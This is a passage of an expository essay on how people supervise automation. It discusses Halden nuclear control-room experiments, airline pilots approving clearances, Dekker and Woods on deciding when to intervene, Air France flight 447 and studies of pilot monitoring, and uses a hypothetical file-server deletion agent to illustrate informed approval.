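The researchers also came to doubt the idea of a degree of automation. For a 1998 experiment, plant experts had sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification by counting the automatic devices at work in each scenario, how long they ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. They also quote a US aviation working group, which reported that some airlines had defined strict levels of automation for their pilots and then gave them up, because pilots switch autopilot features on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit an ordered set of levels. A designer cannot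 easily apply a rule about raising or lowering the degree of automation if it is this hard to determine in a real workplace.

### Five criticisms

Christopher Wickens, who coined the term "lumberjack effect", replied with two of his co-authors on the meta-analysis and another colleague. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) welcomed the experiment's realism but made five criticisms. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), standing by their sceptical conclusions. They defended the experiment again in 2024, after Endsley had taken up most of the criticisms.

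The most important criticism is that the support system kept working while the plant failed. According to Wickens and colleagues, a proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable, or had it suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical state of the relief system. A working system may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one may help more. If so, the lack of harm from automation is unsurprising. Endsley criticized the study in other respects but rejected this point and considered the stuck valve representative of many automation failures.

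Their second criticism was that the questionnaire measured whether operators knew which parameters mattered, not whether they knew the current values. An operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness has strong enough validation in process control, and that freezing a realistic simulation disrupts the work. They added that the stuck valve kept causing trouble, so operators had to follow its consequences throughout the scenario rather than just recall an isolated event afterwards. They pointed out that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. These replies make the questionnaire a reasonable compromise, but they do not show that operators with more automation knew the current state of the plant better. Operators filled in the questionnaire after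 the scenario, when a crew that had been confused for ten minutes might have worked out what had happened.

Even if awareness did rise, that would not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment with coloured boxes, people understood the situation better when the computer helped to choose, probably because they had more time to look. Endsley argued that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for attention, and that the Halden crews had no such tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews were dealing with several problems at once.

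The third criticism concerned the operators' own reports of more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of playing down these reports because they did not fit their argument. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation. Both explanations are plausible, but the ratings might also reflect a problem that the performance measures missed. A crew can compensate for poor support by working harder, at least during one scenario, and a designer would want to know that before the system goes into a real control room.

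Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of reaching significance only when the average difference is about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. That is a very large effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller but important one. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the experiment may have had low power to detect effects on response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, calculated a power of 0.94, and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is their best answer to the five criticisms, but the power of 0.94 applies to an effect of an assumed size, and they could still have missed smaller effects.

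The awareness result may be less certain than its p-value suggests, for a related reason. The test's 63 degrees of freedom are consistent with an analysis of 22 individual operators, not eight crews. Members of a crew went through the same events and talked to each other, so their answers were probably not independent.

Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show whether the procedure system helped the crews in normal operation. If it did not help, the system may have changed their work too little for a failure to matter. The French experiment does show a routine benefit from automated procedures, but with different people and a different simulator.

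Wickens and colleagues concluded that the trade-off may or may not apply to complex workplaces, which seems right. Jamieson and Skraaning had written that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems", but eight crews and one kind of fault are too little evidence for that claim. Applying the student results to a control room also goes beyond the evidence.

Endsley tried to fill this gap by citing a list of 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation, 58% of which she attributed to pilots being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of what an automated system is doing, but not that they do so more often as automation increases, because the list leaves out the flights on which automation failed and the crew recovered.

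### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve grew into a wider debate in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They argued that researchers define automation failure either so narrowly that they exclude real accidents or so broadly that the term explains little. They examined three aviation events and proposed three kinds of failure caused by automation, along with a separate group of human and organisational errors. The table lists the three kinds with explanations and examples, and its last column applies them to the file server.

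| Kind of failure | Control-room example | File-server example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary: the automation loses a function | The procedure system loses power | The agent crashes halfway through the deletion |
| Systemic: the automation works as designed, but something it depends on is wrong | A faulty sensor reports the wrong pressure and the automation acts on it | A recent migration has reset the dates of last use, so the agent lists current contracts as unused |
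| Interaction breakdown: the design misleads the person | The system enters a mode that the operator does not know about | The agent has stopped asking for approval in this folder and the administrator has not noticed |

The stuck valve is closest to the systemic kind of failure. The procedure system had no defect, but it could not continue, so to the crew its support had stopped. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy*, similarly argue, in general terms, that operators regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, goes further and places failures in a system of several people and machines.

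Wickens and colleagues were therefore too strict if they meant that only a defect in the support system counts. For a pilot or operator who has to take over, it does not matter at first whether the computer or a sensor broke. But their objection is still relevant, because some failures are easier to see than others. When the valve stuck, the procedure stopped, so the crew could tell that something was wrong. If the procedure system had marked the valve as closed and moved on, the crew would have had to discover the error themselves. The Halden experiment did not test this second situation, which depends much more on attention.

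The three categories do not capture this difference well, because a systemic failure can either stop the automation, as it did here, or leave it running on false data, as in the table. Endsley also objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the three categories. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this and said they were collecting the evidence in simulator experiments on systemic failures at Halden.

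### Later experiments, mostly with novices

These questions are becoming more pressing because the next generation of reactors will probably use more automation, partly to save money, as *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) notes. The more recent experiments have greater control over conditions but use less experienced participants or simpler tasks.

*Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015), from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, reported two experiments with a simplified process plant. Participants without nuclear experience controlled the plant in one of four ways. They did everything by hand, chose from actions the computer proposed, decided which tasks to delegate to the computer, or watched it do everything.

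In the first experiment, a pump failed to start automatically when a valve opened, and participants had to run it by hand, as they had practised. Those who could choose what to delegate performed about as well as those who chose from proposed actions. Other results did not match earlier research. In the second experiment, which varied the faults and operating conditions, more automation improved performance in normal operation but reduced awareness and worsened performance when something failed. People who chose from the computer's proposals handled faults about as well as people working by hand. Those who could delegate performed closer to the fully automatic system in normal operation, but gained no advantage in awareness or handling faults.

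The faulty pump also shows that the definition of failure matters. Oxstrand and colleagues called it an automation fault, but to the participant it would have looked much like the stuck valve at Halden, because in both cases a component malfunctioned and someone had to step in. The results may therefore differ more because of the participants and the simplified plant than because of the kind of fault. Oxstrand and colleagues asked for further experiments with experienced operators in a realistic setting.

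Another experiment, published in 2021, compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. Operators performed well with the most automated version and reported a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell, whereas it rose in the Halden study of very similar work. In an earlier plant simulation, awareness was about the same in automatic and semi-automatic modes. Designers therefore cannot assume that automating a procedure will raise or lower awareness.

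Only one of these newer experiments compared a system that waits for approval with one that acts unless stopped. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had students run an emergency procedure alone with both kinds of automation. In management by consent, the system carried out actions when the operator approved them, so the human was in the loop. In management by exception, the system worked largely by itself while the operator watched and could intervene, so the human was on the loop for most actions. Critical decisions still needed approval.

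The students reported more time pressure when they watched the system work by exception (an average of 28 points out of 100) than when they approved each action by consent (19). Overall workload was also slightly higher by exception (25 compared with 22), but the difference was not reliable. Time pressure was probably higher because someone who watches has to keep up with the system, while someone who approves each action sets the pace. However, the students responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task when working by exception, so they may have had more attention to spare even though they felt hurried.

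Schreck and colleagues also compared the consent condition with an earlier experiment, in which students worked in crews of three without automation. The earlier participants reported a higher workload, at 31 points. Crew size and the order of the steps also differed, so automation may not explain the difference. The experiment measured workload and trust but not situation awareness, so it does not show which of the two arrangements gave students a better understanding of the plant's state.

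The Halden experiment is still the most realistic of these tests for faults that stop the procedure or show up in the plant, and its results show no sign that more automation made licensed crews slower or worse at dealing with them. This is some reassurance for designers if the automation halts visibly and trained people are at hand, as with a file-server agent that stops because a disk has failed. The results don't show how well people would handle an agent that keeps running and deletes the wrong files.

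## Airline pilots asked to approve the aircraft's plans

The crews at Halden could tell that something was wrong because their procedure stopped. A flight computer can load a faulty route and present it for the pilots' approval with no such warning. Aviation researchers began to worry about this around 1990, when the US regulator was preparing to introduce data link, which sends a controller's instructions, called clearances, to the cockpit as digital messages. Over the radio, a pilot hears the clearance, reads it back and types it into the flight management computer, which then guides the aircraft. With data link, the computer can load the clearance itself, and the pilot only has to accept it.

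Accepting a clearance in this way is management by consent, which keeps the pilot in the loop and corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the pilot overrides it, so the pilot is on the loop, at level 6 or above.

A single flight usually involves both approving and monitoring. The pilots approve a route before take-off, and the computer may then follow it for hours while they watch. A mistake they approved on the ground may not affect the aircraft until much later, and on a long flight the pilots on duty by then may be a relief crew who did not approve it.

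### What pilots prefer

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent or management by exception. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. They shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

Low stakes are a good reason to shift, since a wrong action then does little harm. Time pressure is a weaker reason, because letting the automation go ahead may free some attention for other work but doesn't make a hurried pilot's check more thorough.

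The survey also suggests that pilots cannot count on overriding the automation in time. About 78% said that automation had surprised them, and many found the automation too easy to override, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that more than three quarters of the problems pilots described with overriding involved reprogramming the computer rather than taking the controls.

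### Eight descents, each with a conflict

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want from it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different, deliberately introduced conflict, and the pilot could prevent its effects by refusing the proposed action or intervening.

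*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot did not expect or want, by doing too little, too much or something different.

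Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

In Olson's example of such an extra action, the 757's flight management computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot selects a different landing runway. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But sometimes the change is only to a parallel runway, and the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the limits. In approving the runway change, the pilot has then also approved the deletion without realising it.

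According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all the instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. If the automation does too little, the expected change is missing where they are looking. If it does something extra, the evidence is somewhere they have no reason to look, which is why they miss it. A goal conflict is probably easier to catch because the faulty instruction is in front of them, and they can compare it with what they know about the flight.

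To detect one of the errors, pilots had to open a particular page on the flight management computer. Nearly a quarter of those who opened it still missed the error. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout, which was full of similar-looking numbers.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation, found that trust and experience also mattered. High trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection, but so did low trust in the automation, which is the opposite of what warnings about complacency would suggest. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so have a poorer idea of what it will do. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation handled a clearance wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience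 to make up for it. The pattern with experience could easily be chance, because the study divided just thirty pilots into groups.

Pilots on ordinary flights may do worse than these pilots did, because nearly all the clearances they receive are sound and they have less reason to be suspicious.

### Pictures, words and typing

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, measured how often nine airline pilots detected different errors in clearances. The pilots received a mixture of sound and faulty clearances in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, either by voice, as text, or as graphics on the flight displays. In some runs the computer loaded the clearance after two keystrokes, and in others the pilot typed it in. Some faulty clearances led into thunderstorms, and others contained a routing error, such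 as a runway number that did not exist at the destination.

| Faulty clearances | Share detected | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Into bad weather | 96% | Yes |
| With a routing error | 55% | |
| All, shown as graphics | 91% | No |
| All, shown as text | 78% | |
| All, given by voice | 76% | |
| Routing errors, computer loads the clearance | 64% | No |
| Routing errors, pilot types it in | 42% | |

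Pilots spotted bad weather so well partly because the weather radar and the route appeared on the same display. When the new route was also drawn there, they immediately rejected every clearance into a storm. With text or voice clearances, they rejected a little over half immediately and caught nearly all the rest later in the procedure.

A routing error is less obvious because controllers often change routes for reasons that pilots cannot see. Odd routes are often correct, so an approver cannot reject one just for being odd. Hahn and Hansman also planted clearances that sent the aircraft back the way it had come, but left these out of the routing results because pilots could not tell them from normal instructions. One pilot remarked that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

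Pilots seem to have caught fewer errors when they entered each clearance themselves, which is surprising if receiving information passively reduces awareness. The difference was not reliable, and the simulator's keyboard differed from the one in the aircraft, which may have made typing harder than usual. Hahn and Hansman suggest that data entry took attention away from the route.

Olson and Sarter found the opposite for one kind of error. When clearances loaded automatically, pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. They also knew less about the aircraft's current state, so when it unexpectedly climbed they intervened late or began troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Both results could be right, because automatic loading leaves pilots time to think about the whole route, but they may lose track of details such as the current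 altitude. If so, making an approver do some of the work by hand will help only if that work shows her the information she needs. For example, typing the deletion command herself would not show the administrator which files are contracts.

### The dilemma of management by exception

If people approve faulty plans, one alternative is to let the system run and save their attention for real trouble. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor made a similar recommendation, that managers read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out everything unusually good or bad.

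In the 1990s, proposals for "free flight" would have put air traffic controllers in a similar position. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, while controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot to try out this arrangement. The participants studied mock pages from future handbooks, then used a static radar picture to work through an incident together, with no hard time limit.

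In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting failed too. Nobody knew how high it was, or whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space required. The group then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but that would have overloaded an already busy controller. Taking command of only the nearest aircraft might have made matters worse, because the pilots behind them would still be choosing their own paths. A general warning would have contained little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.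 In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't "have all the parameters".

Dekker and Woods conclude that a controller cannot decide when to intervene without also considering how. Early on, she does not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to intervene with many of them. That slows traffic, overloads her and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If she waits, she learns which aircraft are in danger, but by then she has time to instruct only a few and must take detailed control of them while the situation worsens.

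Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene, either. After a narrow escape, they are likely to intervene earlier. But when they intervene early, they don't find out whether they needed to, so they may drift back to intervening later, until the next narrow escape.

The study shows why the choice is hard, but not how often controllers would get it wrong. It involved four controllers discussing a still picture, and Dekker and Woods did not compare free flight with the existing system. If anything, the result is more striking because the controllers had no time limit and still could not agree on an intervention.

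Regaining awareness also takes time when there is no emergency. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* modelled how many drones one operator can supervise. Even with highly automated management by exception, the predicted number fell by 36% once the model included the time drones wait because the operator has lost track of the situation.

### Whether alarms and displays can help

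According to Dekker and Woods, an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold does not solve the problem, because the designer faces the same choice when setting the threshold. A low threshold produces warnings before there is enough evidence to justify acting, while a high one alerts the controller only when the trouble is already advanced. An alarm may also measure the wrong thing. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but the controller needs to intervene only if their pilots are not dealing with it, which is much harder for a computer to judge.

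Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on target. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lacked such a display. After the aircraft lost an engine at high altitude, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level, and the crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected the autopilot, the forces caught them off guard, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. A clear display of how much force the autopilot was using would probably have prepared them.

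Better displays can shorten the time a supervisor needs to understand a situation, but they can only show information the system has. Such a display would not have helped much with the silent aircraft, because nobody trying to solve the problem knew its altitude or intentions.

Easier interventions can help where displays cannot. In one of Dekker and Woods's scenarios, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general which area to avoid than to direct each one separately. Suppose stepping in imposes a burden C and would prevent a harm H, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Stepping in is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, so a lower C justifies stepping in at a lower p. Waiting gives a better estimate of p, but it reduces how much of H the supervisor can still prevent.

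If pausing the file-server agent takes two minutes and could save five hours of clean-up, the administrator should pause it whenever she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 2 in 300, or about 0.7%. She therefore needs hardly any evidence, whereas an air traffic controller needs a great deal before holding up a rush hour of aircraft. Dekker and Woods say that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma, which is plausible for air traffic. But a supervisor who can pause a system with little disruption need not face it, provided she is watching when the doubt arises.

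### What an approver needs to see

A supervisor can give informed approval only if the request shows everything that will change, including changes she did not ask for. A pilot who selects a parallel runway should see the altitude limits that are about to disappear, prominently marked. The request should also show the proposal next to the current state, so that a pilot who sees an instruction to descend to 12,000 feet also sees that the aircraft is already at 11,000.

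A pilot also has to see how the automation has interpreted her instruction. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. To know what they had commanded, the crew would have needed to see the resulting flight path, ideally drawn against the terrain. Olson adds that automation should show why it is acting as well as what it is doing, since some of its goals come from designers or controllers rather than the pilot.

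A second approver is a poor substitute for this information. Olson cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors, because both pilots understood the situation in much the same way. He recommends procedures that give pilots enough time to check and that focus on catching errors while pilots are instructing the automation, because monitoring afterwards often fails.

On the file server, a person who approves the request "Delete 4,000 unused files?" consents to a goal. To give informed consent, they would need to know that "unused" means nobody has opened the files for two years, that thirty of them have no copy outside the backups, and that tonight's backup will overwrite the last backup containing those thirty. A better request would include these facts and list the thirty files first.

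## Air France flight 447 and the monitoring pilot

Pilots who have approved a route spend most of the flight on the loop, watching the autopilot follow it. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected at night over the Atlantic. Two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand and lost control in less than a minute. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

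The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the accident. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives a second-by-second account of what the crew did and much of what their displays showed. The account is detailed enough to apply Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating), though the report does not use them itself. The recorders cannot show what a pilot noticed but did not mention.

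### From cruise to stall

Shortly after 2 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, as the aircraft was entering a belt of tropical storms. The co-pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The monitoring co-pilot was 37 and had 6,547. They discussed the turbulence ahead, turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid clouds on the weather radar, and slowed slightly. Neither mentioned that ice crystals might block the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At this point the crew lacked level 3 awareness of that risk. The radar was little help, since crews in similar incidents had seen no significant returns on their own path.

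At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, with an alarm and a warning light, because the measured speeds no longer agreed. Ice had probably blocked the probes. The flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The co-pilot who was flying said that he had the controls, and 11 seconds after the disconnection his colleague said that they had lost the speeds. Both had therefore perceived the main symptoms, but they did not work out what to do about them, which is a gap at level 2. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust, but neither man called for it. The central screen listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic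 thrust, but did not show the cause, which several of the aircraft's computers had detected. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

Meanwhile the co-pilot flying was countering a roll with large stick movements and also pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. According to the BEA's simulation, its altitude would have changed little if he had left the stick alone. The instruments showed the climb, but the monitoring pilot was reading fault messages and noticed it only about 20 seconds after the disconnection, so until then he lacked level 1 awareness of the flight path. He then asked several times for a descent. The co-pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display recovered and showed that they had lost about 50 knots. Neither pilot seems to have anticipated that the climb would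 use up the speed they needed to stay in the air, a failure of level 3 awareness.

The stall warning had already sounded twice, briefly, in the first ten seconds. At 2:10:51 it started again and went on for 54 seconds. The co-pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays showed the same speed again, 185 knots, but the crew never mentioned the stall. They lacked level 1 awareness if another alarm and the workload kept them from hearing the warning, or level 2 if they heard it and thought it was false. The BEA left both possibilities open. The co-pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast, since he later said he had the impression that they "have speed".

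When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning depended on those readings. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then pulled up again and the warning stopped. No display showed the angle of attack itself, so the captain had to diagnose a stall from a high nose, a rapid descent and an intermittent warning.

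The BEA judged that, two minutes after the disconnection, only a very determined crew who understood the situation might still have recovered. The crew therefore had little chance of recovering during the last two minutes or more of the flight. They had 46 seconds from the disconnection to prevent the long stall warning, and perhaps another minute to respond to it.

### How much monitoring explains

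A lapse of vigilance does not explain this accident. The crew noticed the disconnection immediately, had changed course two minutes earlier and showed no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording. The co-pilot flying had full authority and was completely engaged, but he did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

Monitoring better explains the crew's surprise. Little happens in cruise and the autopilot is very reliable, so the BEA considered that any crew would have been startled. Monitoring also explains some of the poor handling, because airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small.

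But other crews coped with the same surprise. The BEA studied 13 similar events on other A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. There was no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed either, although all but four recognised that their airspeed readings were unreliable. They mostly kept the nose and thrust roughly where they had been, which was enough until the probes cleared. Flight 447 differed in its long nose-up input. The BEA offered several explanations for this input, including stress and the co-pilot's earlier wish to climb above the clouds, but could not settle on one.

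Training left both co-pilots badly prepared. Each had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but not at high altitude and without the stream of fault messages they met over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls only at low altitude and when they expected the warning.

Crew coordination was also poor. The captain had left without giving instructions for crossing the storms or formally naming his deputy. He had implied that it was the less experienced co-pilot, who was flying, but the monitoring co-pilot soon took the lead. The monitoring co-pilot asked for a descent without giving a target, and neither man said what he was trying to do. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick. When the monitoring co-pilot briefly took control, his colleague took it back almost at once without announcing it.

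Some of the difficulty came from the cockpit's design. The missing fault message and the intermittent stall warning contributed, as did the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning they returned with an instruction to climb, which the co-pilot flying may have followed. The BEA recommended changes to all three features, along with training at high altitude and exercises that surprise the crew.

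### What pilots miss when they monitor

Flight 447 provides little evidence of how well pilots monitor an aircraft when nothing dramatic happens. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured this with 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each was the monitoring pilot for two arrivals and one approach in a NASA simulator, lasting about 16 minutes each. The main measure was the altitude callout, a routine announcement that the monitoring pilot makes as the aircraft nears an assigned altitude. About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

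The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one of the 16 made every callout. They did no worse on the last callout of a flight than on the first, so there was no sign of the vigilance decrement. Interruptions and wandering thoughts seem to have mattered more.

| Circumstances | Callouts made |
|---|---|
| Only monitoring when the callout was due | 93 of 113 (82%) |
| Talking or operating equipment when it was due | 11 of 26 (42%) |
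| Arrival, thinking about the flight when next asked | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| Arrival, thinking about something else | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach, thinking about the flight when next asked | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| Approach, thinking about something else | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Gaps between instructions plausibly explain the reversal between arrival and approach. On an arrival, each assigned altitude directly follows the last, whereas on an approach the pilots wait for the controller's next instruction. Of their 38 reports of unrelated thoughts, 32 came during these waits. When the flight gave them safe moments to let their minds wander, they seem to have done so mostly then. But the groups are small, and pilots were asked about their thoughts as long as two minutes after the callout.

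Pilots also reported more unrelated thoughts when they were monitoring (41%) than when they were the pilot flying with the automation fully on (21%), although in both roles they were mainly watching the automation. A sense of responsibility may keep people's attention on a task even when they have no manual work to do. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives two counts for what appears to be the same monitoring condition, and the other count works out to 33%. In Casner and Schooler's earlier simulator study, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), pilots' minds often wandered while reliable automation was working well.

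A missed callout is much less serious than a missed emergency. A pilot may see the altitude and forget to say it, and the partner had been told not to volunteer help. However, these pilots missed a quarter of their callouts even though they knew someone was watching.

### Which skills fade

For a second study in the same session, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had the 16 pilots fly eight more segments with different amounts of automation. With only the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand but followed the computer's guidance. With the flight director off too, they had to work out from the instruments where to steer. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should go next.

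Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. Their thinking was weaker, for example when they had to track the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating the mental picture needed for this is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the problems with this work were the worrying ones.

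This fits Bainbridge's warning about rarely used knowledge, but only partly fits her warning about manual skill. The study tested each pilot in a single session, so it cannot show how good they had been before, and some may never have been good at navigating without a map. It also does not show that manual flying skill resists decay in every situation. The co-pilot of flight 447 handled the stick badly at an altitude where he had no manual practice and in a control mode he rarely encountered.

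### Counting accidents

The 26 accidents and incidents that Endsley cited against the Halden study came from a list by the human factors researcher Valerie Gawron. Endsley counted about 15 that involved pilots who were out of the loop or unaware of the situation.

Lists of automation-related accidents tend to miss the flights on which the crew recovered, so they cannot show how often takeovers fail. Such a list would include flight 447 but could easily leave out the 13 similar flights. The BEA's count of similar events was also incomplete, because it left out several for lack of information. The lists also depend on which accidents investigators call automation-related.

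### Hand flying, callouts and a second pilot

In 2013 the American and European regulators both encouraged airlines to give pilots more practice in flying by hand. The skills study supports this advice only in part. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises hand control, which had held up well in the study. Switching off the flight director as well, in good weather and light traffic, would exercise the pilot's thinking. Neither kind of practice near an airport prepares a pilot for a stall at 38,000 feet, which is why the BEA asked for simulator exercises at high altitude. In the summer of 2009 Air France introduced an extra session that included an approach to stall and high-altitude flight in the backup mode. Such training is sensible, but there is only indirect evidence that it will work the next time a crew is startled.

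Airlines also try to make monitoring more active. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was so absorbed by a burned-out light bulb that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Everglades. Airlines then made one pilot responsible for monitoring and introduced set callouts. IFALPA's *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations, calls for renewed attention to these tasks in every phase of flight. Casner and Schooler's results show that formally assigning a pilot to monitor does not ensure that the pilot pays attention. Their study had no comparison group without callouts, however, so callouts may still be much better than nothing. Their figures suggest keeping radio calls and other jobs away from the moments when a callout is due. The pilots in the study made no apparent effort to do this, perhaps because many of those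 jobs came from other people.

A second pilot is the oldest safeguard against one pilot's lapses. If two pilots each missed a quarter of the callouts, and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss only one in 16. But lapses are often related, because both pilots look at the same displays and may be dealing with the same distraction. In 2013, none of the pilots in the cockpit of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco noticed in time that it had become dangerously slow. On flight 447, the second pilot did notice the climb, and the BEA considered his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the moment, but the crew still failed to correct the error.

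### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft makers and regulators have considered whether one pilot could watch the aircraft in cruise while the other rests, which European officials call extended minimum crew operations. A further step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set up a project to examine both ideas and said it aimed for safety "at least equivalent" to that of current crews. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

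In June 2025 EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits, and that more research and new technology would have to come first, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce: a pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and the loss of cross-checking. Its title overstates the finding, because EASA did not show that one pilot in cruise would be unsafe and accepted that a different cockpit might change its conclusion.

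IFALPA doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks of removing the second pilot to a tolerable level. Its members have jobs at stake, but the burden of proof surely belongs with those who want the change. Flight 447 gives some support to both sides. Two pilots did not save the aircraft, but a lone pilot making the same inputs would have had nobody to tell him that he was climbing.

### Why flying is safe anyway

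Highly automated airliners are extremely safe. This may seem hard to reconcile with people being such poor monitors, because poor monitoring should lead to far more crashes.

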